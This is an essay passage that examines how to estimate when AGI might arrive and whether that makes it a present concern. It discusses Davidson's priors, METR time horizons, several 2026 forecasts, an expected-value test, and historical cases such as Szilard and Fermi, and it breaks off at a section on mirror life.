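Knowing that a danger is possible is not enough to make it a present concern. If it were, every danger that physics allows would be one. No known law of nature prevents a government from steering an asteroid into the Earth, or an inventor from building von Neumann's self-replicating machines and losing control of them as they turn forests into copies of themselves. No known law forbids an antimatter bomb either. Half a gram of antimatter meeting half a gram of ordinary matter would release about 9 × 10¹³ joules, roughly as much as the Nagasaki bomb. Yet few people think we should be preparing for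 antimatter bombs, because laboratories have only ever made billionths of a gram of antimatter.

The rule also supports opposite precautions. Possibility alone would be a reason to hold AGI back, since an AGI could kill a great many people, but also a reason to hurry, since a plague that only an AGI could stop might do the same.

A defender of the rule could reply that concern comes in degrees, and that every possible danger deserves a little. But possible dangers are endless, and dividing our attention among them requires some idea of how likely each one is, how soon it might come, or what we could do about it. The defender could also point out that large companies are trying to build AGI, while nobody is trying to build an antimatter bomb. This is a good reply, but it abandons the rule by appealing to what people are doing instead of what physics allows. So this reductio shows that being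 possible isn't enough to make AGI a present concern, but it doesn't show that AGI is no concern today.

### Cases chosen after the fact

People who argue about AGI often cite historical cases, and Szilard is popular with those who warn about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book about the danger of superhuman AI, recounts how Fermi called the chain reaction a "remote possibility". BJT's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation* gives similar examples, including Wilbur Wright's estimate that flight was fifty years away and a 1903 *New York Times* editorial that predicted a flying machine would take between one million and ten million years. Such stories suggest that experts tend to dismiss things shortly before they happen.

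Sceptics prefer to compare AGI to fusion, or to point to the failed predictions of AI researchers. In *Ways to think about AGI*, Evans cites Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, who claimed in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away.

Everyone who chooses these cases already knows how they turned out. Szilard's patent seems far-sighted to a reader who has heard of fission and can ignore the parts that were wrong, but as Wellerstein points out, readers in 1935 could not do this. With hindsight, a writer can use the history of flight to show either that experts are too gloomy or that enthusiasts are too hopeful. In May 1782 the French astronomer Joseph de Lalande declared it entirely impossible for a man to rise into the air and float there, and two men did so in a balloon 18 months later. Yet Cayley's "soon" was more than ninety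 years early.

Inventions that never arrived are harder to remember, and few people mention the nuclear-powered aeroplane in arguments about AGI. The United States spent about a billion dollars trying to develop one between 1946 and 1961. No law of nature ruled it out, but the shielding was too heavy, missiles and conventional bombers did the job better, and the government gave up.

This forgetting can badly distort the record. Suppose experts dismiss 100 proposed inventions, and five of them appear within ten years. The experts were right about the next ten years in 95 cases, but people write books about the other five. A reader who knows only those books will conclude that experts are always wrong, and may even take an expert's dismissal as a good sign for an invention.

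The sceptics' list of failed forecasts has a different problem, which is that we would expect a long run of failures whether the invention is coming next year or in 300 years. Even if an invention does eventually arrive, most of the people who said "soon" will have been wrong, perhaps for centuries. Their failures are some evidence that the problem is hard, but they don't settle when it will be solved. Evans calls it a basic fallacy to argue that because people were wrong about one technology, they must be wrong about another. He adds that the past mistakes of AI scientists are still a reason to hesitate, which seems right.

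Historical cases can be more useful for asking what is missing than for guessing a date. Evans compares AGI with the Apollo programme, whose engineers had a theory of gravity, understood why their rockets worked, and knew how far away the moon was. He argues that AI researchers have no equivalent knowledge, since they lack a theory of general intelligence and do not know why language models work as well as they do. If he is right, their position is closer to that of Szilard, who in 1934 did not know whether the element he needed existed, than to that of Wilbur, who in 1901 could name the missing part. Neither man could have given a reliable date.

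### Three separate questions

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, separate the issues that the word "possible" tends to run together. They are political scientists at Georgetown University, and they contrast "transformationalists", who think AGI could arrive soon and transform society, with "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that any position in this debate depends on answers to three questions:

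1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we tell if we had achieved it?
2. What time frames are appropriate for predictions about technology?
3. Will technological progress accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate?

The argument from brains concerns only the first half of question 1. Someone can accept it and still give any answer to the other questions.

Question 2 is about how much history a forecaster should use and how far ahead to look. The inventor Ray Kurzweil draws a single curve of increasing order from the Big Bang to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. The economist Daron Acemoglu limits his estimates of AI's effects to ten years. Fisher and Severini also recall the historian Henry Adams, who began with the rate at which coal output was doubling and came to believe that thought obeyed a law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted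 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Progress since then has been rapid by most standards, but it has not matched his prediction.

On question 3, Kurzweil's main opponent is the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth follows S-curves, which rise steeply and then level off at a ceiling. The usual formula is K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and m is the time when the curve reaches half of K. Long before m, the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential curve K·e^(r(t − m)). When the S-curve has reached a tenth of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% higher, and noise in the data could hide the difference. By the halfway point, the exponential is twice as high. People who agree about all the data so far can therefore still disagree completely about the future. Modis has also had trouble finding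 the ceiling. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising.

Fisher and Severini prefer to describe progress in terms of bottlenecks and the innovations that overcome them. Progress stagnates when bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, and accelerates when innovations grow faster. They cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. At that rate, keeping up the same pace would take eight times as much research effort after 39 years. This is a reason not to assume that progress will accelerate, but progress in a field could still hold steady or even speed up if spending on research grows quickly enough.

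Fisher and Severini conclude that people who expect AGI soon have a heavy burden of argument. They say these people must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. The last demand is too strong. The Wrights did not need exponential progress in aeronautics, because they were only a few steps short of flying, and someone who believes that AGI is a few steps away doesn't need it either. Nor would exponential progress establish that AGI is close unless we also knew how far there was to go. People who are confident that AGI is centuries away also need answers to questions 2 and 3. Fisher and Severini acknowledge that every position needs these answers, though they direct this argument mainly at transformationalists.

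### What possibility contributes

Although possibility doesn't give a date, it does affect what probability we should assign to one. The chance that people build AGI by some year T can be written as

P(AGI by T) = P(AGI is possible) × P(AGI by T, if it is possible).

If there is zero probability that AGI is possible, the probability of it arriving is zero for every year, and no amount of progress in AI should change that. Evidence that AGI is possible removes this reason for assigning a probability of zero.

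The formula also limits how much such evidence can raise the estimate by itself. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is possible, and a 10% chance of seeing it by 2050 if it is. Her overall estimate is 5%. If the argument from brains convinces her completely, and she learns nothing else, the estimate rises to 10%. Someone who was already 95% sure that AGI was possible would go only from 9.5% to 10%. Neither estimate can go above 10% unless the second factor rises, and the argument from brains gives no evidence about that factor.

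Even when something is physically possible, there can be other reasons to give it a very low probability. Jefferson could accept that flight broke no law of nature and still consider it practically certain that nobody would fly a powered aeroplane by Christmas 1822. But he could not reject a flying machine without looking at the plans, the way a physicist rejects a perpetual motion machine. According to Wright and Wright, after several expensive failures and the deaths of two pioneers, the public around 1900 classed people who believed in flying machines with the inventors of perpetual motion.

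## From possibility to a probability by a given year

The argument from brains doesn't help estimate the chance that people will build AGI by a given year, assuming AGI is possible. One way to estimate that chance is to use the history of AI research, without considering how the machine would work. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines a woman who went into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field of research. Every year she receives a letter stating how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use, and whether anyone has built AGI. So far nobody has. Davidson asks what she could reasonably believe about the years ahead.

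Tom Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He put the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 at about 8%, and found anything from 1% to 18% plausible. This was an estimate for someone in 2021 who knew only that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020. Davidson calculated that the figure would fall to 4.6% if there was still no AGI at the end of 2025.

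### Counting failed years

Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that either produces AGI or fails. He assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster starts with a first-trial probability, f, the chance of success she would have given the first year of research. She lowers her estimate as failures accumulate.

How fast she lowers it depends on a setting that Davidson calls the number of virtual successes. With one virtual success, she reasons as if she had seen one success in 1/f trials before the research began. If f is 1/100, she starts with one success in 100 trials. After 70 real failures she has one success in 170, so she gives the next year a chance of 1/170. In general, after n failures the chance for the next year is 1/(n + 1/f).

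To find the chance of success within ten years, she first works out the chance of ten more failures in a row. With f = 1/100 this is 169/170 × 170/171 × … × 178/179. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, which leaves 169/179. The chance of at least one success is therefore 10/179, or 5.6%. The same cancellation works for any m years after n failures:

P(AGI within m years) = m / (n + m + 1/f − 1).

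Seventy years have passed since 1956, so n = 70 gives a forecast from 2026, and m = 10 takes it to 2036. The resulting probability is about 12% if f is 1/2, 5.6% if f is 1/100, and 2.6% if f is 1/300.

The choice f = 1/2 comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever go that well, so the choice is not neutral, though it may seem so because it treats success and failure alike. The result also depends on the unit of time, since the chance for the same ten years becomes 99% if each trial is a month instead of a year. Davidson used Laplace's rule to calculate a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, which he rejected as too high for these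 reasons.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson chose f by looking at reference classes, which are groups of past cases that AGI might resemble. He considered the most informative class to be ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 successes of this kind, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he made a cautious adjustment and gave AGI a 25% chance within its first 100 years of effort. That makes f about 1/300 by the formula.

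His other reference classes gave roughly similar numbers. A notable mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, though Davidson doubts that solving one is much like building AGI. He counted two past developments that transformed work and society, and inferred that f should be below 1/130, since AGI is less likely than a transformative development of any kind. He also checked that his method would not predict too many transformative technologies. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten, and he put the expected number arriving within a decade at less than 0.5, which suggests an f below 1/100.

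Davidson settled on a range for f from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central guess. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more. This matters because f affects the answer more than any other input.

With f = 1/300, counting each calendar year as a trial gives only about 4% by 2036. Davidson's estimate of 8% is higher because he also defined trials by effort. Defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done gave him about 8%, and defining it as a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system gave about 15%. Under both definitions, a decade of rapid growth contains many more trials than a decade of slow growth. He gave the three versions equal weight, set aside a tenth of the total for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and adjusted the weights for the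 failures so far. The result therefore depends on his 2021 forecasts of hiring and spending. For example, his central estimate assumed that developers would spend at most $1 billion on computing for a single system in 2036.

### If AGI might be impossible

The formula assumes that AGI will eventually arrive if people keep trying. A forecaster might instead start with a 20% probability that it is impossible. Seventy years of failure should raise that probability, because an impossible project is certain to fail. The size of the increase depends on how likely the failures would be if AGI were possible. In that case, the chance of n failures in a row is (1/f − 1)/(n + 1/f − 1), and applying Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability that AGI is impossible.

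| First-trial probability | Chance of 70 failures if AGI is possible | Probability that AGI is impossible, after 70 failures | Chance of AGI within ten years | The same chance with no doubt about possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 95% | 0.7% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 59% | 30% | 3.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 81% | 24% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The most optimistic forecaster ends up with the lowest estimate. She thought AGI would be easy if it was possible at all, so after 70 failures she is nearly convinced that it isn't possible. Similarly, someone who was sure she could find her keys within a minute if they were in the house will conclude after an hour that they are somewhere else, while someone who expected the search to take all day will keep looking.

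Davidson reports the same effect for 64 failures and the 16 years to 2036, and the formulas above reproduce his figures. With a 20% initial weight on impossibility, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 1.2% at f = 1/1000 to 7.9% at f = 1/50, then falls to 5.9% at f = 1/10. His table ends at f = 1/10, but Laplace's f = 1/2 would give about 1.1%. He considered the large shift towards impossibility a strong reason to keep f below 1/20.

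So the argument from brains should change some people's estimates much more than others'. If it removed all doubt that AGI is possible, it would raise the first forecaster's estimate from 0.7% to 12%, but the third forecaster's only from 2.0% to 2.6%. Even the first forecaster's estimate should rise by less than that, because brains show only that no law of nature forbids AGI. "Impossible" in this calculation also covers anything else that would make people fail forever, such as a design too complicated for anyone to find.

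The calculation also weakens a common argument on the other side, that AGI must be far off because people have tried for 70 years and failed. For someone who started with f = 1/300, those 70 years of failure lower the chance of AGI in the next year only to 1/370. A very low estimate therefore has to come mostly from an initial belief that AGI would take centuries.

### Objections to counting years

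People have arguably tried to automate their work since ancient times. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that if the count starts there and every year gets the same chance, AGI was as likely in any year of antiquity as it is today. Davidson deals with this awkward result by giving early years less weight, in proportion to population or economic growth.

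A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, went further and denied that there is any clear-cut "first trial". In his view, the earliest attempts at an invention have almost no chance of success, and later ones have little more, until the prerequisites are in place and success becomes nearly inevitable. He argued that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison found a good filament by testing thousands of plant materials, more or less as the model assumes. The first commenter answered that Edison's tests took up only a short period at the end of almost a century of work on electric lighting.

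The objection fits the history of flight too, and Davidson accepts that a constant chance is unrealistic. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so success is very unlikely in the early decades. When he gave both models the same chance of AGI within the first 100 years, their yearly chances differed by no more than a factor of about two after 50 years. The results are similar because neither model includes information about how many steps remain. This defends the method well for the woman in isolation, but someone who knows how many hard steps remain should not use it.

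The more serious objection is that the method does not account for what AI systems can do. The woman's estimate would be the same whether the AI of 2026 could write software or only play draughts. Davidson lists this among the weaknesses of his framework and acknowledges that some people consider AI's current capabilities the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI, but it could now make them too low.

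### Multiplying the required steps

A forecaster who wants to consider the details can list everything that has to happen and multiply the probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), written for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance of each step by 2043, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

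| Step | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one human | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
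| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. It is so low partly because the contest asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took to mean machines already deployed at scale. Even a clearly superhuman AGI would not count if it was expensive to run. But a machine doesn't need robots to do intellectual work, or low running costs to be dangerous. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance that the algorithms would be invented by 2043 at 60%, so the 0.4% should not reassure a reader who worries about the first few such machines.

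The lowest number in the table also depends on a disputed estimate that a brain performs between 10^20 and 10^21 operations per second, and on the assumption that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. Davidson uses an estimate by his colleague Joe Carlsmith, who put the computing power needed to match a brain at around 10^15 operations per second. If Carlsmith is right, the computing power required is at least 100,000 times smaller, and the gap in cost largely disappears.

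The usual reply to such estimates is that they understate the chance when the steps are correlated. Ten steps with a 60% chance each have a joint chance of 0.6% if they are independent, but 60% if a common cause makes them all succeed or fail together. Steps towards AGI probably do have common causes. Once the algorithms have been invented, AI can help to design chips and robots, and investors have a strong reason to pay for factories.

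Multiplying the probabilities of correlated steps is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that theirs do. They raised their probability that chip factories would expand, because demand for chips would be higher in a world on its way to AGI, and they also raised their probabilities of war and regulation. They concede that a framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but think that theirs is fair. However, people find it hard to imagine all the earlier successes at once, and small errors in the same direction multiply. If the true chance of failure at each step is half what Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated, so that a 60% chance of success becomes 80% and a 16% chance becomes 58%, the product rises from 0.4% to 12%.

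Davidson also tried treating AGI as a set of separate achievements. When he assumed 100 achievements and kept the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same, his estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 6.9%, because the chance moved from the early years of research to later ones. He also assumed that the achievements are independent, which he admits is fairly unrealistic, because it means that solving several easily would be no reason to expect the next to be easy.

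### Measuring the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, provides the best-known direct measurement of progress. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model spends on them.

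In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days under METR's previous set of tasks. The new tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Over three years, doubling every 131 days multiplies the horizon by about 330, and doubling every 165 days by about 100, so the choice of tasks considerably affects any extrapolation.

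Some people use this trend to forecast when AGI will arrive. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and that this pace suggests a median of three years to AGI, although it also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. A forecaster has to decide how long a horizon an AGI would need. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach a month of full-time work in about 14 months, a year of work in 28 months, and a 40-year career in 49 months. A career is 480 times as long as a month, but the horizon would grow from a month to a career in about three years. The choice of target therefore matters less than whether the trend continues and whether METR's tasks resemble the rest of intellectual work.

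There are reasons to doubt both. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, but rises steadily elsewhere. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to grow from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in the horizons of earlier models may reflect this flat stretch, and nobody knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks that take months.

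METR has also had trouble finding tasks that are long enough. In May 2026 it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It may also skip some models because of limited capacity, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new results. By November METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research and development are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

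The November results were weaker where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers. An AGI would also have to choose good research directions, and it takes much longer to find out whether a choice was good.

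Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the measurements exaggerate what AI can do even in software companies. Data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI showed that models could handle only much shorter pieces of real research work than the measurements suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict if extended. Four months is a short period, and Naam had little or no data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But work inside a company is closer to what an AGI would have to do than an automatically scored test is, so his evidence is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as the length of job that a model can take over.

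### Whether progress is speeding up

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

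Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. The benchmark index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR estimated the overall acceleration at 1.3 to 3 times. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgment.

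In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the report moved many people towards earlier dates. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors without human help. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, but acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit bottlenecks. He also notes that the acceleration is hard to see in public models alone and becomes clear only when unreleased ones are included.

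If the acceleration is real and lasts, it halves the time to AGI. Someone who expected AGI to take 40 years at the old rate should now expect 20, and someone who expected six years should now expect three. Measuring the rate of progress can't show which of them is right, because they disagree about how much progress AGI requires.

### Forecasts from 2026

Other forecasts rely on the judgment of many people. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions), and published its latest results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, instead builds its own models of AI progress. The three groups' forecasts also differ in what they predict.

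| Forecast | What has to exist | Conditions | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Most of the panel must agree that it exists. The years assume that this happens before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
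| Metaculus, "weakly general AI", July 2026 | One system that passes a modest Turing test, does well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and learns an old video game | The system must meet every criterion | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system", July 2026 | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, does well on exams and programming problems, and assembles a model car | The system must meet every criterion, including the physical one | October 2032 |
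| AI Futures Project, *AI 2027* | A "superhuman coder", as good as the best human programmer at AI research tasks, but faster and cheap enough to run in many copies | A scenario, in which AI speeds up AI research | March 2027 |

2050 is the median year only if AGI arrives before 2100, so someone who shared both of the median expert's views would assign a probability of about 40% to AGI by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is the strictest of the four. A system could do most office work well and still not meet it because it was a mediocre judge or editor. In another 2026 report, the institute warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

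The Metaculus questions have the opposite weakness. They use specific tests so that nobody can dispute the result, but a system might pass them all without being able to do a scientist's job. A superhuman coder would be even narrower, though it might bring AGI closer by speeding up research.

AI Futures relies more directly on METR's measurements than the other forecasters do. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), its researchers Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for time horizons. If Naam is right that horizons on real research work are growing more slowly, AI Futures' dates are too early. The dates from the panel and from Metaculus may be too late if METR is right that AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, because both sets of forecasters answered months before METR published that finding.

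## When a future danger becomes a present concern

Forecasts for AGI range from a few years to several decades, and nobody knows which is right. Anyone deciding whether to prepare now therefore has to act on a probability. Even a low probability can justify preparing, just as people buy fire insurance though few expect a fire this year.

### A test with four factors

One way to decide is to estimate how many lives preparation would save on average:

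expected lives saved = P(the danger arrives within the lead time) × P(it does great harm, if it arrives) × (share of that harm that work begun now would prevent) × (lives at stake).

The first factor leaves out arrivals after the lead time because people can wait to prepare for them. If preparation takes ten years and the machine is fifty years away, people can start in forty years and still finish. If the machine is eight years away, work begun today will be unfinished when it arrives, and each year of delay leaves more of it undone.

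Suppose that the lead time is ten years and that the chance of AGI within it is 4%, about what Davidson's method gives for a first-trial probability of 1/100 and a 20% doubt that AGI is possible. Suppose also that AGI would have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that work begun now would remove a tenth of that danger. Nobody has measured either of these last two numbers. With eight billion people alive, the result is

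0.04 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 8,000,000,000 = 3,200,000 lives.

This is an average over very unequal outcomes. There is one chance in 2,500 that the work saves everybody, and otherwise it saves nobody.

The expected benefit then has to be compared with the cost. If the work costs $100 billion, each life it is expected to save costs about $31,000. The US Department of Transportation will support safety measures that cost up to about $13 million for each death they prevent, so the work easily meets that standard. But charities that hand out malaria nets can save a life for roughly $5,000, so a private donor might save more lives by funding nets. Starting now also has to be better than waiting, since people who start later may know more.

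People who disagree about AGI usually disagree about one or two of the factors. In the table, each row after the first changes only one number.

| Factor changed | New value | Who might argue for it | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 3.2 million |
| Chance of AGI within ten years | 50% | Someone who thinks current methods are nearly enough | 40 million |
| Chance of AGI within ten years | 0.1% | Someone who thinks essential ideas are missing | 80,000 |
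| Chance that it kills everyone | 0.1% | Someone who thinks people will keep control of it | 32,000 |
| Share of the danger that work now removes | 0.1% | Someone who thinks nobody can prepare for an unknown machine | 32,000 |
| Lives at stake | 80 million | Someone who expects at worst a disaster on the scale of the Second World War | 32,000 |

Even at 32,000 lives, the $100 billion comes to about $3 million a life, which a transport department would pay. So a sceptic who disputes only one factor may still have to accept the conclusion. A sceptic who puts both the chance of AGI and the share of the danger that present work removes at 0.1% gets 800 lives at $125 million each, and can reasonably refuse to spend the money. Someone who thinks early work is useless doesn't need to dispute anything else, because the product is then zero. If the work made the danger worse, the product would be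 negative.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Soon after the discovery of fission, two physicists argued about how to treat a small probability. In *Reminiscences*, Leo Szilard recalled that early in 1939 he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University, to tell Enrico Fermi that splitting uranium probably released neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that physicists should keep it secret. Rabi reported that Fermi answered "Nuts!"

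Szilard and Rabi went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what he meant, he said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% was not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a 10% chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

Rabi objected to calling a 10% chance remote without considering the stakes, though he did not dispute the figure. Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility that the chain reaction would work, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that it would and taking precautions.

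That the chain reaction worked is only weak evidence that Fermi's 10% estimate was too low, since things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. *If Anyone Builds It*, which retells the story as part of its case about AI, warns readers not to draw a lesson from it about every remote possibility.

Someone who agreed with Rabi still had to work out what could be done. One option was to test whether uranium released neutrons. Szilard borrowed $2,000 from an inventor and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939, he and his colleague Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. At that price, the experiment would have been worth doing even if the chance had been far below 10%.

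Secrecy was harder, because it would work only if rival laboratories in several countries all held back their results. Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris to propose it, but Joliot's group published in March. Fermi then saw no sense in withholding anything, and the head of his department at Columbia eventually decided to publish. Secrecy and the experiment addressed the same danger, with the same probability and stakes, but they differed greatly in how much they required and how likely they were to help.

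That summer Szilard and his friend Eugene Wigner began to worry that Germany would get uranium from the Belgian Congo, and they went to see Albert Einstein about it. The visit led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt, which helped start the American bomb project. Germany never built a bomb. Szilard's precaution against nuclear weapons therefore helped create them. In cases like this, the third factor can be negative.

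### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known argument that dangerous AI is too distant to work on. In an early 2015 interview reported in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". That December he used Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, instead of Mars, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). Fortune (2016) reports that he did not object to other people forming committees to study the problem, but did not want to be on one.

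Ng's claim that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away concerns the chance of arrival. His claim that he didn't know how to work on it productively concerns the share of the harm that early work would prevent, and it could be true even if AGI were ten years away. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, because Ng added "I don't know", and someone who can't say whether evil AI will take hundreds of years or thousands has little basis for being sure it won't take forty. He has also disputed the chance of great harm, and *ASI existential risk* quotes him as saying that he doesn't see how superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

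It would be silly to work on overpopulation on Mars today, both because it is far off and because there is practically no chance of it happening before anyone has time to respond. Nobody lives there, a population would take generations to grow, and the settlers would see the problem coming and could deal with it as it developed.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, that Ng's comparison was false because people were already devoting huge resources to making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there. Settlers would have years to deal with crowding but only minutes to deal with a lack of air, so they would have to solve the air problem before they landed. Russell's comparison is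 better if the first AGI could do great harm soon after people switch it on, while Ng's is better if the danger would grow slowly and people could correct their mistakes as it did.

### An asteroid and an email

Russell also argued that when to worry about a problem depends on both when it will occur and how long a solution will take. If astronomers detected a large asteroid that would hit the Earth in 2069, we would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because we can't say in advance how much time the work would need.

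Delay would also make the job harder. To miss the Earth, the asteroid must end up at least one Earth radius, about 6,400 kilometres, from where it would otherwise have been. Ignoring the shape of its orbit, a push 50 years before impact has to change its speed by about 4 millimetres a second, while a push one year before has to change it by 20 centimetres a second, 50 times as much.

Russell's asteroid example is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a danger fifty years away can't be a present concern, but it assumes most of what people dispute about AGI. The asteroid is certain to arrive, nobody doubts that it would do great harm, and engineers know what they would have to do to it. These assumptions put the first two factors close to 100% and make the third high.

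TIME's *Stuart Russell* recounts another comparison, from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. An alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic out-of-office reply. This is closer to the case of AGI, because the recipients would not know what the aliens were like or which preparations would help. But the aliens say they are coming, whereas AI companies can only say they are trying to build AGI. To match the worked example, the aliens would have to write that they have a 4% chance of repairing their ship within ten years and will probably be friendly. Most people would still want someone to look into it, though they might not want a worldwide emergency project.

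### Mirror life

Biologists recently had to make this kind of decision about a real technology. In December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* in *Science*. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

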